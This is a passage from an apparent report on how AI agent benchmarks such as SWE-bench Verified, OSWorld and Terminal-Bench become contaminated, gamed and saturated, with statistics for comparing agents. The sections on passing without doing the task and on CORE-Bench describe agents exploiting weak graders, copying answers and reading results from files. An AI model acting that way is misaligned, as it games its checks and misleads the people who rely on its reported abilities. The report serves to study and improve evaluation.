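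No fixed correction can remove this effect, because the best scaffold depends on the model. Liu and colleagues compared two scaffolds and found that one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. The differences may also partly reflect how much work each team put in. One team submitted the same scaffold and model three times, on different dates, and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

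A better scaffold usually adds real ability, because people can use it for their own work, but that ability is narrow if the developer has tuned the scaffold to the 12 projects in SWE-bench. When a test is meant to rule out an ability, it is good practice to try many scaffolds and keep the best.

### Remembering the answers

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, so a model's training data can include an issue and its fix without any developer intending it. In one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that made OpenAI suspicious of GPT-5.2, the hidden tests required a Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. A programmer fixing the issue at the time could not have looked this up because version 4.1 did not exist yet, though many Django programmers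 would know it today.

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and gold patch, and 15 turns to question each model. It could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed the answer.

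All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the fix for a Django login problem from a fragment of the issue, including the exact condition the programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, along with the programmer's comment, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to produce details of the issue and the fix, down to the line numbers.

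This is strong evidence that models from three developers had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples without saying how often the questioning succeeded, so its results don't show how many points memory adds. A model may also fail to use something in an ordinary attempt that it can recall after 15 turns of questioning. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, because they knew details that the tests required but the issue left out.

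Researchers outside OpenAI have tested for memorization by withholding information that a model should need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models an issue and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked them to name a file that needed changing. The models were right on 60% to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on at most 53% of tasks from other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas. Leaving out issues that mentioned the file did not remove the gap.

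In another test, the models saw the code just before each passage the human programmer had changed and had to write what came next. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these matches could be coincidence, because a changed passage may be only a line or two long.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) found a larger gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From the issue alone, the models named every file that needed changing in 63% to 65% of Verified tasks, but in only 8% to 19% of tasks from two other collections. Part of this gap may exist because the other tasks require changes to more files. When the models could see a list of the project's files and needed to name only one correctly, they did about as well on one set of newer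 tasks as on Verified.

Both studies measure familiarity but not how much it raises the score. An agent taking the real test can search the code, so it may find the right file even if it remembers nothing.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the effect on the score in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the SWE-bench Verified projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part around the bug. In Django, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They kept the bug and the tests the same.

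| Model | Original score | Disguised score | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

Gemini's loss may be the largest partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Each model kept most of its score, so the models were not just repeating memorised answers. The new names caused most of the loss. In one Django task, the agent found the same fix in both versions, but took 217 actions in the disguised project and 37 in the original.

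Some of the lost points reflect real knowledge of the software rather than memorised solutions. A programmer who had used Django for ten years would also struggle if everything in it were renamed. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks created after its release. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This is weak evidence that the disguise adds no difficulty, because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion of its score as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer.

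Some newer models can reproduce much longer pieces of code from memory. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests agents on building whole programs from a specification, with each task based on a public GitHub project. It measures the share of 12-token stretches in the agent's code that also appear in the original. This share was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task.

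Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 also have two of the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified. Memory may partly explain those scores, although *E2E-SWE* did not test the models on SWE-bench. Developers can reduce the problem by excluding tasks that a model appears to have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for such tasks before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and left them out of its headline scores.

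Liu and colleagues found that the ten best submissions did not do detectably better on older tasks, as would be expected if models remembered older fixes better. This seems to be evidence against memorization, but every task dates from before SWE-bench's release in October 2023. A model trained in 2025 could have seen all of them, so age might make little difference.

### Practising on copies

Developers can also train an agent on something that closely resembles the test. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This requires an environment that thousands of agents can use at once, and real websites usually block that kind of use.

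Start-ups build copies of popular websites to train AI agents. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a company called AGI copied United Airlines' website so closely that United's lawyers sent a takedown notice. The company removed the logo and renamed the site "Fly Unified". It also built versions of Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail called Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail. The article states that an agent that learns to use the copy can use the real site too, but gives no measurements of how well the skill carries over.

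Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build these environments. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A start-up employee estimated that customers asked for environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

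Some of this material closely resembles the public tests. Barber and Denain describe coding environments in which a model has to fix a bug so that a project's tests pass, as in SWE-bench Verified. The company Prime Intellect has offered to pay for environments based directly on prominent benchmarks. The developer of OSAgent trained its agent on OSWorld's own virtual machines.

Practising on copies teaches an agent a skill, unlike memorising a patch. Microsoft's *Echoverse* has twelve artificial environments for training computer-use agents. Two of them each drill one kind of control in many forms, date pickers in one and nested filters in the other. Filters and sorting were involved in more than half of Operator's failures on live websites in 2025, so this training addresses a weakness that users would notice.

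Once an agent has practised heavily on LibreOffice spreadsheets and Chrome settings, a high OSWorld score is much weaker evidence that it can use a program it hasn't practised on.

### Altering the test

XLANG Lab collected about 300 complaints about OSWorld before it released the repaired version in July 2025. The lab reported that groups had gradually begun running their own private versions of the test. Some modified the tasks to get higher scores, which made the results "increasingly opaque and incomparable". The lab did not name these groups or estimate how many points they gained.

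Many private changes were probably honest repairs. If a shopping website starts blocking automated visitors, an agent cannot do the task, so it is reasonable to replace the website, as XLANG Lab itself did. But a developer has more reason to look for faults in tasks its agent fails than in tasks it passes, so even honest repairs can raise its score. Developers also gained little by reporting faults, according to XLANG Lab, so rivals might keep losing points on tasks that one team had already fixed.

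A test can change without anyone editing a task. In one OSWorld task, the agent must copy a picture to the cursor's position in a document. The setup program opens the document and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor in place. If the word processor has not finished loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else. A faster computer could therefore raise an agent's score.

None of these changes makes the agent more capable. They may make a score more accurate if they remove broken tasks, but an outsider cannot tell whether they do without seeing exactly what the developer changed. XLANG Lab set up its verified leaderboard to address this problem.

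### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also exploit a weakness in the checker to get credit without attempting the work. This differs from an attempt that produces a wrong patch but happens to pass flawed tests.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated system that looks for such weaknesses and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, an earlier round of the work covered eight benchmarks and scored 73% on OSWorld, also without doing any of the tasks. That score is slightly above the human baseline.

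Wang and colleagues were trying to break the benchmarks, so their results show only what developers could do. But they also list real cases. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, which would have put it just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from material it could access. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. A boost this large can put a weaker system at the top of a leaderboard if other systems don't get the same boost.

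This can happen without any developer intending it. Training rewards whatever gets a high grade, so a model may learn to exploit a weak grader in its training environment. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named such exploitation as a top concern when judging an environment's quality, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year.

Benchmark makers can fix many of the weaknesses. Wang and colleagues alternated between attacking a benchmark and repairing it, and after at most three rounds their system could no longer find a way to cheat on WebArena or OSWorld. The repairs do not correct scores published earlier, and a more capable agent might find weaknesses that this system missed.

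A gamed score shows that an agent will take a forbidden shortcut when one is available, which safety researchers want to know, but it doesn't show whether the agent can repair software or use a spreadsheet. A leaderboard that records only passes and failures doesn't show which passes came from shortcuts.

### What competition paid for

Some of the points gained through competition reflect real improvement. Developers spend money on training agents for coding and office work because customers will pay for agents that can do it. An agent that has practised filing thousands of expense reports is probably better at filing them. Barber and Denain report that training on coding tasks has already improved models, although they give no figures.

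Practice on copies of OSWorld's tasks cannot explain all the progress on the benchmark, because some of it came from models that nobody had trained specifically to use computers. XLANG Lab reported scores of about 5% for GPT-4o and up to 23.0% for OpenAI's later o3, and attributed such gains to better general training and reasoning.

Evidence from outside these benchmarks also suggests that agents have improved. In METR's study of maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, which SWE-bench does not score. Agents also improved greatly on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. Those tasks are public, so developers could have practised on them too, but the agents still had to complete them on real websites.

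The most reasonable conclusion is that agents improved a great deal, and that their scores on the most popular tests rose somewhat more than their abilities did. This gap probably varies between developers, because they trained on different data and screened it with different degrees of care.

### How could an outsider tell the difference?

The most obvious check is to test the model on tasks created after the developer trained it. A lower score on the new tasks is not conclusive, because they may be harder. GPT-5.4 mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the 110 newer tasks, but nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

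A better way to detect memorization is to sort tasks by date and compare two models. Suppose model A's training data ends in December 2024 and model B's ends in December 2025. B leads A by ten points on tasks from 2025, which only B could have seen, but by three points on tasks from 2026, which neither could have seen. The seven-point difference may well come from B's memory of the 2025 tasks. Harder tasks in 2026 are a less likely explanation, because they would lower both models' scores.

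Experts can also write tasks from scratch, so that there is no public fix for a model to memorise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses tasks written by specialists for codebases they know well. It selects tasks that are difficult for current models and awards partial credit, so a model's score on it is not directly comparable with its score on SWE-bench Verified. A large difference between the two scores would not show how much the model had memorised.

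When new tasks are scarce, an evaluator can check whether a model remembers the solutions to old ones. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving the model the same task in several separate sessions. Its solutions should vary if it works them out each time, but stay the same if it remembers one. The test would be more informative for a long patch than for a one-line fix, which any competent programmer might write the same way each time.

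To detect narrow training, an evaluator needs websites and programs that the developer has not copied, as well as new tasks. An agent that has practised on a copy of Airbnb may do well on a new Airbnb task and badly on a hotel's own booking page. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so the evaluator would probably have to build some sites and programs privately and keep them off the internet. Agents doing about as well on these as on familiar sites would be good evidence of a general ability to use computers. If they did much worse, the public score would still fairly describe what they can do on the sites they practised on.

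## When does a leaderboard stop separating the best agents?

Suppose a developer publishes one honest run, has not trained on the tasks and has not tampered with the checkers. Its agent scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and a rival's agent scores 79%. The lead could still be luck, because the benchmark's 500 tasks are only a sample of the repairs programmers might want, and the rival might have won on a different 500.

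### The margin of error in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as if someone had drawn them at random from an endless supply of similar ones. The score then estimates how often the agent would succeed across the whole supply. The typical size of the error in that estimate, called the *standard error*, depends on the score and the number of tasks:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

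For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The range within about two standard errors of the score will contain the agent's true success rate roughly 95% of the time. The error is much larger on OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld, because it has only 108 tasks, as Epoch AI notes.

| Example score | Standard error | 95% range |
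|---|---|---|
| 80% on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 85% on OSWorld-Verified (369 tasks) | 1.9 points | 81.4% to 88.6% |
| 44% on OSWorld 2.0 (108 tasks) | 4.8 points | 34.6% to 53.4% |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful for all three benchmarks. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. If an agent that could do one task from a template could always do the others, WebArena would effectively have about 241 tasks, and the standard error of a 74% score would be 2.8 points instead of 1.5. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so an agent that is good at Django gains on many tasks at once. When Miller allowed for related questions on a reading test, the standard error tripled.

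Some of the error comes from luck in the agent's attempts, and a developer can reduce that part by running each task several times. In an example where the agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, Miller calculates that making four attempts per task instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds of it. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks, so only more tasks can reduce it.

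A developer might care only whether a change to its agent helped on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, but scores still vary by chance from run to run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain on the benchmark takes about 9 runs, and a one-point gain about 36. Thirty-six runs are 18,000 attempts, and few developers would pay for that many to confirm a one-point gain.

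### Comparing two agents task by task

If an outsider knows only the total scores of two agents, the errors in both scores add to the uncertainty about the gap between them. For two agents that score around 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 2.5 points. The gap would have to be about 5 points to be *statistically significant*, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

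Comparing the agents task by task is more sensitive because both attempted the same tasks. If the sample happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. A *paired test* therefore uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not.

Suppose agent A solves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 385. The three-point gap is not significant if one compares only the totals. But suppose A alone solved 20 tasks and B alone solved 5. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, divides the gap of 15 tasks by the square root of 25, the number of tasks that only one agent solved. The result is 3, well above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so A is very probably better. If A alone had solved 50 tasks and B alone 35, the gap would still be 15, but the result would be only 1.6. The agents would then have different strengths, and the gap could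 easily be due to chance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they add precision without more runs. But they require each agent's result on every task. The SWE-bench website publishes these results for most submissions. When a system card gives only a total score, outsiders can only make the weaker, unpaired comparison.

Two agents may differ in ability even when the gap between their scores is not statistically significant, because the benchmark may be too small to show the difference. A safety evaluator therefore should not conclude from a tie that a new model is no more capable than its predecessor.

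### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used the same reasoning to measure how saturated a benchmark is. Their index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the five best models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1, which is complete saturation. If the gap is one standard error, S is 0.37, and if it is two, S is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

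On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. Akhtar and colleagues report a standard error of 3.4 points for this gap, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

That standard error is large for 500 problems because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks with its square root, so 500 problems count as about 22. They do this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If all 500 problems counted, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and S about 0.14, which is low on their scale. When they counted every task across all their benchmarks, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one is saturated.

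Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from *stagnation*. In both, the best models' scores are too close to separate, but a benchmark counts as saturated only if those scores are also near the highest achievable score. That maximum is usually unknown, so they use the best score so far. With this method, SWE-bench Verified could easily have been mistaken for saturated during its plateau at around 80%. The jump to 93.9% in April 2026 showed that it had only stagnated, but the index could not have shown that beforehand.

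### What delays saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. The 60 include SWE-bench but not OSWorld or WebArena. The researchers also tested whether design features were associated with saturation.

| Feature | Association found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks | Less saturation | Adding tasks lowers the index by itself |
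| Recent release | Less saturation | The trend is weak without other factors |
| Private test set | None | Only 4 benchmarks were private |
| Free-form answers, not multiple choice | None | Many other features also differed |
| No templates | None | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |
| Several languages | Less saturation | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
| Tasks selected or written by experts | Less saturation at similar ages | The groups differed considerably in age |

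Age and size had the most consistent associations with saturation when the researchers considered all the features together. The result for size is partly arithmetic, because the index divides the gap by a standard error that shrinks as tasks are added. It is still useful to benchmark designers, since a larger test can detect smaller differences. The effect of age was modest. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

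The result for private tests is the most surprising, because keeping the tasks secret should prevent models from memorising them. But a private test will still saturate if several developers' models become equally good at the tasks. The study included only four private benchmarks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy.

### From three tiers to one

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* provides the most direct evidence about agents. Dong and colleagues grouped the ten best agents on three leaderboards into *statistical tiers*, groups of agents that the benchmark cannot reliably tell apart. They went down each ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the top agent in the current tier. With many comparisons, some agents are likely to look worse by luck, so the researchers adjusted the test to keep the chance of even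 one false split at about 5%.

The scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers in September 2024, but spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier in September 2026. None of the 45 pairs in the 2026 top ten differed significantly. The significance test could usually detect a difference of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between adjacent agents was 1.4 points.

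The finding of a single tier is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the 500 tasks, 59% of the samples gave two tiers. There may therefore be a real difference within the top ten, but not one that would support ranking them from first to tenth.

Each of the top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, but 91% were solved by at least one of them. An agent that solved all of those would have scored about 11 points above the best of the ten, so the benchmark could still have distinguished a better agent.

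These results come from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, which lacked some of the best models. Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, about 16 points above the leaderboard's top score, so SWE-bench Verified could still separate that model from the top ten. But Anthropic's four best published scores, which run from 93.9% to 96.0%, are too close to separate, because two scores at that level must differ by about 2.7 points to be significantly different.

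On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, the top ten also formed a single tier. OSWorld-Verified had two tiers, a leading pair and a tied group behind it, although only seven of its top ten had published results for each task. No two agents in adjacent ranks differed significantly on any of the three leaderboards.

Grading errors add to the uncertainty. Neighbouring agents on SWE-bench Verified are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while the stricter SWE-ABS tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. Regrading with those tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 that had not been tied. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The stricter tests did separate agents better overall, cutting the top tier from 23 agents to 5.

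Developers also make comparison harder by changing what they report. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model or system cards for seven developers' flagship models. Only about a third of the agent results in a card used the same benchmark, version, tasks and test software as the developer's previous card. Readers could not directly compare the other results even with those of the model's predecessor.

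### Why the top agents are so close

Liu and colleagues found that agents with the same score on SWE-bench Verified have mostly solved the same tasks. On the July 2026 leaderboard they used, the two leaders had each solved 396 tasks. Both had solved 378 of the same ones, and each had solved 18 that the other had not.

The ten best agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could help rank them. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of leading agents, the higher-scoring one had typically solved 93.5% of the tasks the lower-scoring one had solved. If the two agents' successes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 77%.

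Difficulty seems to explain more of the shared results than faulty tasks do. Before any of these agents existed, OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long the tasks would take. Of the 285 tasks that all ten agents solved, they put 49% at under 15 minutes and none at over four hours. Of the 51 that no agent solved, they put only 14% at under 15 minutes and 33% at over an hour.

Liu and colleagues then ran McNemar's test on each of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top 30 and found no significant differences. Neighbours' total scores typically differed by one task, but there were 61 tasks that only one of the two solved. With that many disagreements, the totals would have to differ by about 15 tasks to be significant.

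The same test worked well on the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks. Its 24 submissions scored between 0.2% and 52.6%, and 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. So a large enough set of SWE-bench tasks can rank agents that differ enough in ability. A developer can still use Verified to tell a weak agent from a strong one.

The number of tiers also depends on the rule for drawing them. Liu and colleagues found three tiers in the top 30 when they tested each comparison separately, and two when they corrected for the number of comparisons. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) proposes giving each model a range of ranks instead. An agent might then be listed as "between first and eighth" rather than "third", which is closer to what the data support.

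### Fewer tasks, or more?

Removing the 285 tasks that every leading agent solves would save time and money. Terminal-Bench has started to remove such tasks. For version 4.0, its maintainers dropped two because all the latest models had solved them in five attempts out of five. They dropped six others for different reasons, such as solutions being public or models refusing to attempt the task.

Removing such tasks saves money, but it doesn't make the ranking more reliable. Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 using only the 209 tasks that separated at least some of the top 20. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, which would have made the leaderboard look much more informative. Still, none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, because a paired test already ignores the tasks on which two agents agree.

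Terminal-Bench's other changes are more likely to help. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and gave agents up to eight hours per task, so leading models now rarely run out of time. Fewer accidental failures make every comparison less noisy. The changes also mean that new scores can't be compared with old ones. The maintainers now number their versions to show whether agents have to run the tasks again or old runs can just be regraded.

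Separating the leading agents by adding tasks of the same kind would take a very large number of tasks. Suppose two agents disagree on 54 of 500 tasks, with one winning 28 and the other 26. If that pattern continued, the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks to show that the difference was real. Liu and colleagues found that this was typical of the leading pairs that were not exactly tied. If the disagreements instead split 60 to 40, about 900 tasks would be enough. Benchmark designers should therefore look for tasks that one leading agent can do and another cannot, which is harder than finding more tasks.

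Even very large benchmarks may not separate closely ranked models. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that this was too few to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models.

### Scores with room above the human

Dong and colleagues blame much of the problem on pass-or-fail grading. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The checker measures how long the new query takes, passes it if the time is below a threshold, and discards the measurement. An agent whose query barely passes gets the same credit as one whose query is ten times faster.

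They propose keeping the measurement. For each task, the designer picks a baseline, such as the speed of the original program, and a reference, such as the speed an expert achieved. If J is the agent's result, its score is

score = min(3, max(0, log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base)))

The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. Results better than the reference score above 1, up to 3. Work that fails the task's basic checks scores 0, however fast it is.

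Suppose an expert made a program four times as fast. The two ways of grading would give these scores:

| Agent's speed-up | Pass or fail at the expert's level | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times | 1 | 2 |
| 64 times | 1 | 3 |
| 256 times | 1 | 3 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for each doubling of speed, whatever the program's starting speed. Without it, a few tasks with enormous improvements would decide the ranking. The limit of 3 also keeps a few tasks from dominating the score. On the SWE-fficiency benchmark, the expert sped up one program by only 0.1%, and without a limit that task alone would have made up a third of the total score.

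ALE-Bench provides the best evidence for the proposal. Its 40 problems come from programming contests in which competitors look for the best solution they can find. Dong and colleagues graded the same runs in several ways. The contest's own scoring separated the top ten models into three tiers. When models only had to match the median human contestant, five of them passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten formed a single tier. The proposed score restored the three tiers, although with so few problems the third is uncertain. Partial credit that stopped at the human level didn't help, because the differences that separated the models were above that level.

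Raising the pass mark is the more common remedy, and it worked less well. When models had to match the contest winner, the top ten among models released after 2025 formed two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. This is a serious drawback for early warning, because a test on which nearly every model scores zero cannot show that a capability is approaching. The first sign may come only once models already have it.

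Graded scores can also show large differences on individual tasks. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three of which tied under pass/fail scoring. On one task, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times as fast. The overall ranking of the tied models was less clear because each had only three attempts per task.

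The remedy mostly doesn't apply to OSWorld or SWE-bench. Dong and colleagues looked at 30 tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 30 from SWE-bench Verified, and none had a quantity to grade. For example, an agent that is told to delete Amazon's cookies either deletes them or doesn't. With samples this small, up to 10% or 15% of the tasks might still be gradable, but that would be too few for the remedy to work on either benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was better suited, with a measurable quantity in 18 of its 89 tasks.

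Designers could write new tasks that are scored on a quantity, such as speed. In SWE-fficiency, for example, agents speed up real software instead of repairing it. But this tests a different skill, and an agent that excels at making code faster may be no better at finding a bug. Designers could also give long tasks many checkpoints. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 per task, according to Epoch AI, and reports both the share of tasks completed and the average share of checkpoints met. Checkpoints give more information while agents are still failing tasks, but they can't separate agents that meet all of them.

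### What remains after the scores converge

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to replacing a benchmark as soon as its scores converge. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents rerun the code behind published research papers and answer questions about the results. An agent has to install the right software, find the right script and often repair code that no longer runs.

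Stronger agents exposed faults in the benchmark that weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal. Researchers read the agents' logs with a language model's help and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file instead of running the code. After they made repairs and added some new tasks, the benchmark had 39. The best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%, a difference of one task.

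The five best agents scored between 89.5% and 100% on another 19 tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering. These scores were again too close to separate the agents. This is some evidence that the agents had learned the general skill and not just the original benchmark, although with only 19 tasks even a large drop in ability could go unnoticed.

Agents with the same score also differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Dong and colleagues found that the median cost per attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among four tied agents. For a company choosing an agent, cost may matter more than a point of accuracy. It also matters for misuse, since someone with a fixed budget could make over five times as many attempts with the cheapest agent as with the most expensive.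 But prices change often, and a low price doesn't mean a model is more capable.

Nadgir and colleagues also asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was only 32%. Their confidence was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so a user could not have relied on it to decide which results to check. One model scored 82.1% in two scaffolds but got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks, so agents with equal scores can have different weaknesses.

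Finally, they tested whether an agent helps a person do the work. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them alone and half with GPT-5.4. Working alone took about 2.1 times as long as working with the agent. The true difference may be larger, because 5 of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the aided sessions did. In 19 of the 25 aided sessions, the agent needed no help after the initial setup.

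The researchers were also co-authors of the study and knew when they had an agent's help, which could have affected how they worked. No one had verified answers for the 20 papers, so the study measured speed but not accuracy. Because it used new papers instead of the benchmark's own tasks, it gives good reason to keep studying a kind of work after its benchmark saturates, but less reason to keep running the same benchmark.

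## Did the verified versions restore the signal?

Repairing a benchmark takes less work than building a new one, and between August 2024 and December 2025 three teams repaired SWE-bench, OSWorld and WebArena. The repaired versions grade agents more accurately, mainly because they reject correct work less often. But the tasks are still public and no harder than before. On SWE-bench and OSWorld, the best agents soon had similar scores again.

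### SWE-bench Verified: keeping only the fair tasks

OpenAI traced SWE-bench's wrong verdicts to unfair tests, vague issues and test environments so hard to set up that correct patches failed. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators addressed the environments by writing new grading software that runs each task in its own container, a sealed package holding the right versions of all the software the task needs. To find the unfair tests and vague issues, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks picked at random from the original 2,294.

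Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then reviewed each task separately. Each gave one mark from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and another for how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A mark of 2 or 3 meant a serious problem. OpenAI used the worst of the three marks, so a single reviewer could remove a task that the other two considered perfect. Reviewers could also flag other major problems, such as tests that were easy to cheat.

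Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might be unfair. OpenAI also screened for vague issues and other problems, and rejected 68.3% of the tasks in total. It accepted that this probably discarded some good tasks, because it wanted more confidence in the rest. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI kept 500, including as many of the long ones as it could.

GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. If the 500 Verified tasks were typical of all those that passed screening, the same system had solved only about 8% of the rejected ones.

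OpenAI compared scores within each band of difficulty to check whether the rise came only from keeping easier tasks. Scores rose within the bands too, which a change in the mix of tasks would not explain. The screening had therefore removed many unfair failures.

The screening did change the mix of tasks, however. The reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 original tasks, or about 377, would take a developer more than an hour. Only 45 of these are in SWE-bench Verified. About 12% of the long tasks were therefore kept, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. This is probably because a bigger change involves more decisions that the issue doesn't mention, so its tests are more likely to be unfair.

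The smaller benchmark is also less precise. If two agents each solve about half the tasks, a gap of 3 percentage points between their scores would be statistically significant on the original 2,294 tasks, but the gap would have to be about 6 points on 500 tasks.

The screening also missed serious faults in at least 82 tasks that all three reviewers had cleared, according to OpenAI's 2026 audit. The reviewers had concentrated on tests that were too strict and had no separate scale for tests that were too weak, which may be why so many incorrect patches still pass. In its notes on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and cites its own earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. This hardly affects scores, and would lower GPT-5 Mini's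 result on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### How long SWE-bench Verified helped

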